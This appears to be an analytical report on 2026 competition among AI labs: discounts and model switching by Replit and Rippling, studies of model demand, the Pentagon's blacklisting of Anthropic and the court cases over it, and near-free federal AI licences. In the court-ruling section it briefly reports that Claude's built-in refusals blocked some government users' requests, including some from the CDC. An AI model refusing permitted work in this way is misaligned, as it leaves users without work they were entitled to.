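During 2026 OpenAI offered large discounts to companies that were buying from Anthropic, and several moved most of their work to OpenAI. Their decisions roughly show how big a discount it takes to win a customer and how much effort the customer must put into switching. The two best-documented cases are Replit, whose app lets people build software by describing what they want, and Rippling, which sells software to human resources departments. Most of the public detail comes from The Information's *Anthropic’s Margin is OpenAI’s Opportunity*, which Parekh summarised in late October.

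### Replit moved in a few days

Replit had planned to stay with Anthropic, where it already had a discount, but Anthropic would extend the discount only if Replit committed to spending more. OpenAI then offered more than 30% off a contract worth over $100 million a year, and Replit moved the majority of its AI spending there. The code changes took hours and switching Replit's products took a few days, less time than Replit had spent negotiating its earlier contract with Anthropic.

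Few companies could have moved as fast as Replit. According to ZenML's summary of a Replit talk, the company previously did not let users choose the model because each model needed its own set of prompts (the written instructions an application sends to a model), and maintaining several sets would have been too complicated. By the end of July 2026, customers could choose the main model for a task, according to Replit (2026), so the company must have made its product work with several models by then. It had probably done much of the work of switching before OpenAI made its offer. Replit's agent also tests the code it writes and tries again if something fails, which catches some of a new model's mistakes.

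OpenAI and Replit were already working closely. On 30 July OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its low-cost model, by 80%. Fortune (2026) reported three weeks later that Replit was launching a free version of its service that ran only on Luna and planned many more launches with OpenAI.

Replit still uses Claude for some work. On 2 December, a fault that Replit labelled "Anthropic Models Facing Issues" affected its agent, according to the outage tracker Pingoru (*Anthropic Models Facing Issues*, 2026). Replit can therefore probably move work back to Anthropic as easily as it moved it away, and OpenAI will have to keep its price attractive.

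Replit has good reason to watch its costs because its customers also try competitors. YipitData's *Among Replit Users Without a Prior Rival Coding Tool* uses emailed receipts from a panel of American shoppers. Of those who had spent at least $100 with Replit in six months and had not paid for a rival tool, 27.7% started paying for one in the following year, compared with 14.8% of lighter users. The sample is small, with at most 151 heavy users, but it suggests that Replit would risk losing its biggest spenders if it raised prices to cover a more expensive model.

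### Rippling and other customers

In May 2026 Anthropic's models did 57% of the coding work of Rippling's several hundred engineers, and OpenAI's did 16%. By October OpenAI's share was 52% and Anthropic's 18%. Rippling's chief executive told The Information that the company wanted to cut costs and that OpenAI was cheaper. Other suppliers' combined share rose only from 27% to 30%, so nearly all of the share Anthropic lost went to OpenAI.

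Those percentages don't show how much Rippling's spending on Anthropic fell. If its engineers used three times as much AI in October as in May, Anthropic's models were doing almost as much work as before. The move was also easier than replacing the model inside a product, because engineers can correct bad code before it reaches customers but can't do the same for the output of a customer-facing feature.

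Parekh describes several other customers that OpenAI was trying to win or keep:

| Customer | What OpenAI offered | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| DataCamp, online courses | 40% off models if it uses Codex instead of Claude Code | Had received the offer |
| Atomicwork, automated IT support | Free credits, with more from an investor in both companies | Expects to spend almost $300,000 on Codex this year, up from almost nothing, and about $2 million on Claude Code |
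| A US bank with over $7 billion in assets | Twice as many ChatGPT seats for the same price | Has 500 seats for about $40,000 a year |

DataCamp's chief executive said that applying OpenAI's offer to the company's own product could save 80% to 90%. Most of that saving can't come from the 40% discount. For DataCamp to save even 80%, OpenAI's bill before the discount would have to be a third of what the company was paying. OpenAI's models must therefore have been much cheaper for this work before the discount, perhaps because DataCamp would use a smaller one.

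Atomicwork's spending suggests a slower way to change supplier. It trains new engineers on Codex because they have no habits to unlearn, but most of its spending on coding tools still goes to Claude Code. After the bank started moving some work to Claude, OpenAI halved its price per seat to under $7 a month, which shows that OpenAI also uses discounts to keep its customers.

The Information was reporting on OpenAI's success at undercutting Anthropic, so these examples can't show how many companies received similar offers but didn't switch.

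### What happens when a discount runs out

Large customers usually get a discount by promising to spend a certain amount. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* compared what the two labs do when a customer reaches that amount. Parekh's details come from managers at three software companies that buy from both labs. The usual discount is around 15%. Anthropic ends it as soon as the customer reaches the promised amount, so the customer must sign a new agreement or pay more. OpenAI gives customers the rest of the calendar month and one more month to negotiate. Amazon, Microsoft and Google typically continue the discount until the contract ends.

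Losing a 15% discount raises the price by about 18%, from 85 cents to a dollar for the same tokens. The increase comes when the customer is using more than it expected, which gives rivals a good opportunity to win its business. CodeRabbit, a code-review company that spends tens of millions of dollars a year on AI, went from buying mostly from Anthropic to buying mostly from OpenAI within six months.

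Anthropic seems to have given up profit by refusing to match OpenAI's price for Replit, but matching it could have led other customers to demand the same deal. If tokens with a list price of $100 million cost Anthropic $25 million to produce, selling them at 30% off would still have made it $45 million. But more than 100 companies each spent over $10 million with Anthropic in the year to June, or over $1 billion in total, and taking another 15% off their bills would have cost at least $150 million a year. Anthropic was also short of computing power for most of 2026, so it may have been able to sell Replit's share to someone else at a higher price.

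Amazon, Microsoft, Figma and Workday, like OpenAI, were discounting their AI products by September, according to The Information's *Software Firms Discount AI to Keep Customers From Anthropic, OpenAI*. In November, many large customers were renegotiating their annual contracts with the labs. Software companies normally use renewals to get customers to commit to spending more, but some customers were resisting, according to Palazzolo's *It’s Contract Renewal Season, But Some Customers Aren’t Biting*.

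### Cuts in list prices

The labs became less reluctant to cut list prices in 2026. OpenAI cut Luna's price after launch and offered new models at half price to customers who bought through intermediaries such as OpenRouter. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, costs 20% less than the version it replaced, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

A customer that also gets Anthropic's usual 15% discount pays 32% less for Fable 5.2 than the old list price, a saving similar to the discount OpenAI gave Replit. Whether Anthropic is now as cheap as OpenAI depends on which models are compared and how many tokens each needs to finish a task.

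A list-price cut, unlike a private discount, also goes to customers who would have stayed without it, so under Klemperer's "fat-cat" effect the market leader should be slow to make one. Anthropic nevertheless cut list prices weeks after losing much of Replit's business. Competition is the obvious explanation, though Fable 5.2 may also be cheaper to run.

The price gap may even go the other way for people on flat monthly plans. Parekh reports that tests by the research firm SemiAnalysis found a $200 plan from Anthropic bought about five times as much usage as OpenAI's, valued at API prices. This measure favours the lab with the higher API prices, because if Anthropic charges twice as much per token, the same number of tokens counts as twice the value. Even so, Anthropic seems to have been generous to individual subscribers while taking a hard line with its largest customers.

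### VentureBeat's survey of model swaps

Replit's few days of work are far from typical. VentureBeat's October 2026 survey covered people who work on AI for companies with at least 100 employees. It asked whether the company had replaced the model in a working AI system in the past year while keeping the rest of the application. Marshall (2026), in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, reports that 47% said yes. Among them:

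- 70% needed at least a few weeks of engineering work beyond changing the model itself, including 36% who needed more than a month.
- 13% said the swap took almost no effort.
- 55% found that the new model did as well as the old one or better.
- 45% saw performance drop and had to rework the application, or went back to the original model.

Only about 6% of all respondents had therefore swapped models with almost no effort. Some companies that hadn't swapped models may have expected it to be too hard, in which case these figures understate the difficulty of switching.

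But the question covered any change of model, including an upgrade from one version of Claude to the next. A company that stays with its supplier still has to do some of this work whenever it upgrades, so the survey overstates how much extra work it takes to change supplier. VentureBeat also didn't ask why companies changed models or whether the new one was cheaper.

### What breaks when the model changes

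Many companies use a gateway, software that sits between their applications and the labs' models, so that changing the model takes one line of code. The hard part is that engineers have built the rest of the application around the old model's behaviour. VentureBeat's survey didn't ask which parts needed work, but Marshall's interviews and the way these applications work suggest four:

- Prompts. Engineers adjust the wording until one model does what they want. Another model may take an instruction too literally or ignore it.
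- Tools. An application gives the model a list of actions it can take, such as looking up an order. A new model may choose the wrong action or fill in the details in a format the software can't read.
- Tests. Engineers write tests around mistakes they have seen. A new model makes different mistakes, so it may pass the old tests and still fail with customers.
- Fine-tuning. Some companies train a model further on their own examples. That training doesn't carry over to a different model.

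PayPal tried fine-tuning on a shopping agent that was still in internal tests. It had switched the agent to a smaller and faster model, and the extra training made that model more accurate, but not accurate enough. PayPal later decided to do less fine-tuning, partly because it would have to repeat the work for every new model. Companies that fine-tune less give up some accuracy but can switch model providers more easily.

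Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the document-storage company Box, told VentureBeat that changing the harness affects results more than choosing among the best current models. Box now tests combinations of models and harnesses. If Kus is right, a company that owns its harness can change labs fairly easily, while one that uses a lab's harness would have to replace that too.

Software that picks a model automatically could eventually do some of this work. The startup Tetrate sells this kind of software, called a router, and some of its customers no longer care which model they get. Its co-founder, Varun Talwar, admitted that it isn't yet "fully there" in matching models to tasks. Customers start with one team and expand only if the answers stay as good and costs fall.

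### When switching pays

A buyer should switch models when the yearly saving, multiplied by the number of years it will last, is more than the cost of switching plus an allowance for risk. The main risk is that the new model turns out worse and the company loses sales or has to switch back.

For Replit, 30% off a $100 million contract is worth $30 million a year, or about $82,000 a day. If 50 engineers at $20,000 a month each spent a week on the change, their work would cost about $230,000, which the discount would cover in three days. Replit's actual saving depends on what it would have paid Anthropic, but even half as much would cover the cost within a week.

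A company that spends $200,000 a year on models for one application would save $60,000 a year with the same discount. If three engineers at the same salary need six weeks to make the new model work, the switch costs about $90,000 and takes 18 months to pay off. A 20% chance of having to switch back raises that to almost two years. By then both labs will have released several new models and the discount may have ended, so the company should probably stay with its current lab.

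How soon a switch pays for itself depends on how much a company spends on each application, not just on its total spending. A company that spends $2 million across ten such applications would save $600,000 a year, but switching would take $900,000 worth of work, so it faces the same 18-month wait. Replit, by contrast, spends a huge amount on one product. This difference helps explain why wholesale buyers move first and large companies with many separate systems take longer.

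The calculation changes when the company has to replace its model anyway. Suppose its current lab is retiring the old model, and moving to the lab's new version will take $60,000 of work. Switching labs then costs only $30,000 more than staying, and the discount covers that in six months. A lab's upgrades can therefore give its customers a good opportunity to leave.

A few heavy users provide most of the labs' revenue, so that revenue may be less secure than it looks from their customer numbers. A lab could keep nearly all its small customers and still lose a large part of its sales if rivals won over a few heavy users with discounts.

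### Studies of demand for models

Economists have studied customer loyalty on OpenRouter, where a developer can change models almost instantly. If customers stay with a model there, the technical difficulty of connecting to another can't be the main reason.

Fradkin collected daily token counts for 249 models between January and April 2025 and compared usage before and after three releases. Use of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro grew quickly, without an obvious drop in use of competing labs' models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro in usage, even though it cost more ($3 per million tokens against $1.25) and scored lower on a coding benchmark (60.4% against 72.9%).

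Fradkin concluded that customers want different things from models, so a lab can keep selling even if its model is neither the best nor the cheapest. The method can't prove this because it assumes that nothing else important happened around each release and that the release didn't bring new customers to OpenRouter. Developers could also use the early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro only in limited amounts, which kept its usage down.

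In the larger study by Demirer and colleagues, the share of firms using more than one model rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025, though most of those firms still gave over 90% of their work to one model. Even so, the top model on OpenRouter usually held its place for only a few months, and Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share at some point in 2025.

The same study estimated how customers respond to price. Several companies often sell access to the same model, so the economists compared each seller's usage as its price changed from day to day. They found an elasticity just above one, meaning a 10% price cut raises usage by slightly more than 10%. That response is surprisingly small, since customers were choosing between sellers of the same model. Some probably cared more about speed or reliability, and others may not have checked prices every day. A customer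 negotiating a $100 million contract will examine the price much more closely, so the estimate is a poor guide to deals like Replit's.

Firms also used lower prices to buy better models. The German newsletter *LLMs werden radikal billiger* quotes a 2026 follow-up by Demirer and colleagues in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, which found that half of all tokens in January 2025 went to models scoring at least 0.30 on the economists' measure of intelligence, and that by the end of the year half went to models scoring at least 0.44. A discount on an outdated model would probably have won OpenAI much less business.

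*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) covers a longer period and reports that prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. A statistical test put the main change in the trend in May 2024, which Du interprets as the point when competition began to drive prices down faster, though the test can't show what caused the change. Du also found that a standard index of market concentration fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years, roughly from the score of a market split equally between two sellers (5,000) to that of one split equally among five (2,000).

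These studies rely heavily on OpenRouter, which handles only about 2% of the world's monthly AI token use, according to *AI Premium* by Borri, Tsyvinski and Liu. Its customers chose a service designed for moving between models, so they probably switch more readily than most businesses.

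## Anthropic on classified US government networks

Replit and Rippling moved most of their work away from Anthropic to save money. The US military left because Anthropic would not let it use Claude for every lawful purpose, though it liked the model and was still negotiating a new contract in early March 2026. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a risk to national security, and the Pentagon ordered the removal of the company's products from military systems. Anthropic lost a position that had taken well over a year to build, and its rivals didn't need a better model or a lower price to take over the work.

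### How Anthropic reached classified users

In November 2024 Anthropic announced that it would supply Claude to US intelligence and defence agencies through Palantir, which makes data-analysis software for governments, and Amazon. Palantir would offer the model inside its product, and Amazon would provide the computing power. Both already ran systems the government had approved for secret information, so Anthropic didn't have to build one.

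In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users that Anthropic announced publicly in June. The ordinary version of Claude has safeguards that can detect and sometimes block harmful requests. Claude Gov only records a risk score for each request, and Anthropic can't see the scores. This account comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin's ruling in a lawsuit that Anthropic later brought against the Pentagon.

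Anthropic also gave military users looser rules than other customers. By January 2026 these users could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. But the rules always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision. These limits existed only in the contract, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

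In July 2025 the Pentagon chose Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI for national security work (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Each award was worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's ran for two years, so it could bring in an average of at most $100 million a year.

### Why security approval should protect an early supplier

A lab needs several kinds of approval before the military can use its model for sensitive work:

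- The company needs a clearance. Anthropic's vetting for Top Secret work took 18 months.
- The government has to approve the system that runs the model. In June 2025 it cleared Claude for Impact Levels 4 and 5, which cover sensitive but unclassified work. Classified networks are at Impact Level 6, for information up to secret, and Impact Level 7, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026).
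- Every new model has to pass tests. Cloud companies and the Pentagon check each version of Claude before anyone can use it in operations.

A rival that had started an 18-month vetting when it won its award in July 2025 would have finished in January 2027. Even approval for unclassified work can be slow. OpenAI expected the Pentagon to offer its staff ChatGPT in early July 2026 (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). The Pentagon approved it on 31 August, after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*).

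Anthropic's protection was weaker than these delays suggest. Palantir and Amazon owned the approved systems and could run another lab's model on them. In Teece's terms, Anthropic was renting a specialised complementary asset. Its approval for one model didn't carry over to the next, so it had to repeat the testing with each release, as a newcomer would. The Pentagon was both the customer and the body that granted much of the approval, so it could remove Anthropic's advantage.

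### The dispute over two uses

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to add Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal for its staff. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but insisted on keeping the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

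Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. He also said that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to deal with. Amodei accepted that the military, not a private company, makes military decisions. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one.

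The Pentagon considered the restrictions unnecessary because military policy and the law already covered both subjects, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*. It also objected to a supplier having any say over operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

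When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that many other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5pm on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was essential.

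Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon that already relied on them. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

### What the designation covered

Hegseth formalized the designation in early March under two laws. Section 3252 of the military code comes from a 2010 law and covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a national security system. Section 4713 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Either law lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive systems without the usual process for barring a contractor. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) pointed out in an earlier order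 that the government had never before used the Section 3252 label against an American company.

Hegseth's announcement went much further than either law. Under it, a company could not have been a defence contractor even if it used Claude only in its customer-service chatbot. The formal Section 3252 designation barred Anthropic from supplying products, directly or as a subcontractor, for purchases involving national security systems. The Pentagon's chief information officer then told staff to remove Claude from all military systems within 180 days and to write the ban into current and future contracts. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) warned contractors that they might be told to stop using Anthropic's products for work on covered contracts.

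Many organisations acted on the designation before any court could rule on it. The Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. One of Anthropic's partners, with a contract worth several million dollars a year, switched to a competitor's model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence. More than 100 business customers asked Anthropic about the designation.

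### Two courts and two answers

Courts review the two laws in different ways, so Anthropic had to sue in two places.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| First ruling | 26 March: suspended the designation | 8 April: left the designation in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: struck it down | 25 September: upheld it, 2–1 |
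| Appeals | Government appealed the March ruling | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October |

In San Francisco, Judge Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which the First Amendment forbids. She pointed out that the Pentagon's entire justification was a four-page memo by Michael, who had emailed Amodei on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, to say they were "very close" to a deal. Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors' other dealings with Anthropic.

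The majority in Washington concluded instead that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. The majority also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority's main worry was that an overly restricted model could stop working in the middle of a military operation.

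The two courts were partly considering different risks. Lin asked whether Anthropic could sabotage a model after handing it over, and the evidence was that it couldn't, because once the model is on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic can't change it, switch it off or see what users type. The majority in Washington also worried that the refusals Anthropic had already trained into the model could cause trouble without any further action by the company. In 2025, for example, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version.

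But any lab's model can refuse a request or behave unpredictably, and the government conceded in San Francisco that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other models. Anthropic stood out because the Pentagon said it no longer trusted the company. Lin saw that distrust as a reaction to Anthropic's public statements, while the majority in Washington left the judgement to the president and the defence secretary. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

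Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even when there is no sign of bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The full court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse based this prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive branch.

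For now, Anthropic can sell to civilian agencies, and defence contractors can use Claude in their other business, but the Pentagon's own systems remain closed to the company. Winning the case would remove the label and let Anthropic compete again, but it would not restore its old position. Other suppliers would already be doing the work by then, and Anthropic acknowledges in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that the Pentagon may choose its own contractors.

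### Who took over the classified work

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon around the time Hegseth cut ties with Anthropic, and xAI also accepted the Pentagon's terms. OpenAI said its deal included a "safety layer". Amodei dismissed this as "safety theater" in a message to Anthropic's staff that was leaked to The Information.

On 1 May, nine weeks after the break, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on classified networks. The U.S. Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle, SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, and Reflection, a startup that makes open-weight models. The companies agreed to "lawful operational use", wording close to what Anthropic had rejected. The Pentagon did not disclose what the contracts were worth or when the models would be ready, according to WinBuzzer's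 *Pentagon Clears 8 AI Firms for Classified IL6/IL7 Networks* (2026).

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle already had contracts to sell cloud computing to the Pentagon. Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026) reported that the military was also already using OpenAI's and SpaceX's tools in some settings. A new supplier would normally spend months getting this far. Amazon and Palantir, which had helped bring Claude onto classified networks, kept their place there when Anthropic lost its own. Amazon now had its own agreement, and, according to WinBuzzer, Palantir removed Claude from its military products.

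The Pentagon signed the agreements much faster than it replaced Claude. In June it was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 11 September officials said they expected to have all classified work off Claude by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). The Pentagon's own 180-day deadline had passed at the beginning of September, so it missed the deadline by up to a month.

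### How hard Claude was to replace

A move of about seven months is slow by commercial standards. Replit needed a few days to switch models, and most of the model swaps in VentureBeat's survey took no more than a month. The times aren't directly comparable, because the Pentagon had to negotiate contracts and test the new models' security as well as adapt its software. Trade associations told the San Francisco court that contractors among their members were also having to re-engineer products for the government that had Claude built in.

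Seven months is still much shorter than the 18 months Anthropic spent on its clearance. A completely new supplier would have waited longer for approval, but the Pentagon could choose companies that had already been through much of the process. Approval was therefore a high barrier for small labs but a fairly low one for the large companies that Anthropic competes with most directly.

The Pentagon also moved because Hegseth ordered it to, regardless of cost. An ordinary customer would usually need a large saving to justify seven months of work on a switch. The case therefore shows that even a deeply embedded model can be replaced, but not that a customer free to stay would have left.

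Some officials still wanted Anthropic's best technology. In April Anthropic announced that it would offer Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills, for defensive work. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, and NASA began deploying Mythos around that time, according to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Amodei and senior White House officials also discussed working together on it. Mythos had abilities that rivals lacked, and it apparently reopened discussions with the government that Anthropic's older products could not.

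### The revenue at stake

Anthropic told the San Francisco court that if all the government's measures took effect, it would lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-linked customers. It put the total reduction in its 2026 revenue at "multiple billions of dollars". Most of the projected loss must have been revenue from private companies, since the Pentagon's award was worth at most $100 million a year. The ban on contractors' other dealings with Anthropic was therefore the most expensive part of the dispute, and Lin blocked it within a month.

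Anthropic was growing so quickly that even the full loss would have been manageable. If "multiple billions" means $3 billion, it would be less than 5% of Anthropic's run-rate revenue at the end of July, which You and Bye put at $65 billion. The dispute also had no visible effect on sales to ordinary businesses. Ramp's count of businesses paying Anthropic rose sharply between January and April, when the dispute was most intense, though the count probably wouldn't show a fall in sales to defence contractors.

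The risk of another such dispute comes partly from how Anthropic is run. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, says the company must balance investors' financial interests against the responsible development of AI. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic will generally be able to choose most of the company's directors. Shareholders who would rather have accepted the Pentagon's terms will therefore find it hard to make the company accept similar terms in a future dispute.

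### The export-control order of June 2026

The Pentagon moved its own business to other suppliers, but the Commerce Department restricted what Anthropic could offer its customers. On 12 June, the department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the episode as part of what has become a licensing system in practice. An executive order issued in June had called for voluntary cooperation and disclaimed any licensing requirement.

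A nineteen-day withdrawal matters more in this market than it would in most others. If a new model stays ahead of its rivals for three months, the withdrawal uses up about a fifth of its lead. Customers who want the strongest model have to use an older version of Claude or try a competitor's model, and some who try a competitor's may stay with it.

The withdrawal may have contributed to Claude Code's slowdown that summer. But growth stayed weak for a month after the models came back, so the withdrawal can explain only part of it.

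OpenAI also faced some interference, initially limiting the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. If officials delayed every lab's new models equally, each lab would keep its lead, but an order against one lab gives its rivals time to catch up. Such an order also gives customers another reason to keep a second supplier tested and ready, even if they are happy with the first one's prices and models.

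## Near-free AI licences for US government staff

An agency can keep a second AI supplier ready for almost nothing when each supplier charges a dollar or less. Most US government offices have been able to do this since autumn 2025. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, announced governmentwide offers from four labs within 50 days under its OneGov programme. The payments were too small to matter to any of the labs, so the labs were competing for later sales.

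### Four offers in 50 days

On 5 August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA) added ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts that agencies can buy from. The next day, OpenAI became the first of the three labs to offer a nominal price.

| Product | Announced | Price per agency | Term | Who could buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise | 6 August 2025 | $1 | One year | Executive branch |
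| Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government | 12 August 2025 | $1 | Up to one year | All three branches, if Congress and the courts approved |
| Gemini for Government | 21 August 2025 | $0.47 | Through 2026 | Federal agencies |
| Grok | 25 September 2025 | $0.42 | 18 months, to March 2027 | Federal agencies |

The government's earlier contract price for ChatGPT was $191 per user per year, according to the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. An agency with 10,000 users would have paid $1.9 million a year at that price, but paid $1 under the new agreement. GSA (2025) said OpenAI would also provide training and 60 days of unlimited use of its advanced models.

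OpenAI's rivals each expanded on its offer. *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce* (OpenAI, 2025) limited the offer to the executive branch, and six days later Anthropic offered Claude to Congress and the courts as well. Google charged less and included more, such as a search tool for an agency's own files, video generation and ready-made agents, according to GSA. xAI charged even less, $0.42, and promised engineers to help agencies set up Grok. But GSA described the version of Grok that meets federal and military security standards as a separate upgrade, so xAI's offer was more limited than it looked.

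It isn't entirely clear whether the $1 price covered a whole agency or a single user. GSA's original announcements priced ChatGPT and Claude per agency, but GSA's *OneGov Agreements* (2026), a list dated 7 May, prices both at $1 per user. At that rate, the agency with 10,000 users would pay $10,000 a year, still only about half a percent of the old price. The same list shows Microsoft's Copilot as free for the first year and the AI search company Perplexity at $0.25 per agency.

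### What the labs got for a dollar

Built In's *Why Are So Many Companies Selling AI Products to the U.S. Government* interpreted the offers as a bid for long-term federal contracts. If so, they would be an extreme version of Klemperer's introductory bargains, which pay off for the seller only if it becomes harder for customers to leave while the low price lasts.

Staff get used to one assistant and learn what it does well. FedScoop's August 2026 article *OneGov AI deals are ending* said millions of federal employees had been using ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude under the deals, and warned that "behavioral dependency" might lock them in.

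A cheap offer also gives agencies a reason to start the security authorisation that a cloud product needs before staff can use it. FedRAMP, the government's approval programme for cloud services, lets agencies share much of the checking. GSA's *Buy SI* (GSA's website now calls AI "super intelligence") advises agencies to build on an authorisation that another agency has already granted, so adopting a product takes less work once one agency has approved it.

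Connections to an agency's data are probably harder to replace than staff habits. *GSA OneGov Initiative*, a purchase guide from Carahsoft, which resells Claude to the government, says Claude can connect to Slack, Google Workspace and Microsoft 365. It adds that the government version can handle law-enforcement and financial data.

The seller also has some leverage when the offer ends. A later Carahsoft guide said that both the $1 offer and access to Claude would expire after 30 September 2026. An agency that relied on Claude would then have to accept new terms or stop using it.

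PYMNTS suggested the labs might also gain practical feedback and political goodwill. Any goodwill Anthropic gained didn't last, since President Trump ordered agencies to stop using its products about six months later.

### Rules that help agencies leave

GSA tried to limit this kind of dependence. It told Fortune (2025) that it had kept the deals short to prevent one model from dominating. MeriTalk reported that officials also spoke of avoiding "OEM creep", in which suppliers (original equipment manufacturers) gradually become embedded in agencies' systems.

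GSA's *OneGov IT* tells agencies that they still have to follow the usual competition rules when they buy at a OneGov price, which means getting quotes and documenting that suppliers had a fair chance. This matters mainly at renewal, once the sums are large enough to compare, because no rival can save the agency any money on a product that costs a dollar.

The rules have exceptions, though. Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, notes that the Department of Health and Human Services gave Anthropic a sole-source award, meaning it bought without a competition. An agency may be able to keep its supplier if it can show that only that supplier's product meets its needs, and a year of near-free use gives staff time to build that case.

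GSA's contract terms could also reduce competition. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to a proposed AI clause, partly because it might exclude open-source AI. Excluding open-source AI would remove some of the cheapest alternatives to the labs' products.

The British government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and with OpenAI that July, but neither commits it to buy anything. The agreements give the labs access to officials and a chance to suggest uses for their models, but not a large group of civil servants who already use their products when a department decides what to buy.

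### USAi and GenAI.mil

A portal that offers several labs' models behind one login makes it easier for staff to switch between models, because they learn the portal's interface rather than a lab's and the agency can add or remove a model without creating new accounts.

GSA runs a portal of this kind, called USAi, for civilian agencies. It was free until around the beginning of September 2026, when GSA introduced a platform fee and began passing on the cost of usage, according to *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* (Will, 2026). GSA did not disclose the fee. OpenAI's new government agreement has no platform fee, so an agency that uses only ChatGPT will probably pay less by buying it directly. USAi is worth the extra cost only if the agency values being able to switch between models.

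The Pentagon opened its own portal, GenAI.mil, in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. In February 2026 it said more than a million people had used the portal, a count that includes anyone who tried it once. It approved ChatGPT for the portal on 31 August, almost 13 months after OpenAI's $1 offer. It never added Claude, because talks about doing so turned into the dispute over military uses.

OpenAI's low price therefore didn't get it into GenAI.mil quickly. Google had an advantage there unrelated to price, since many military staff must have learned to use Gemini before they could choose ChatGPT. They can now switch easily within the portal, but the Pentagon decides which models it offers.

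### Renewals

The first one-year terms ended in the second half of 2026. In August Birgit Smeltzer, who runs GSA's office for IT products, said it was looking at "what may not have taken flight so much" as it worked on new offers. Some of the near-free products apparently had few users.

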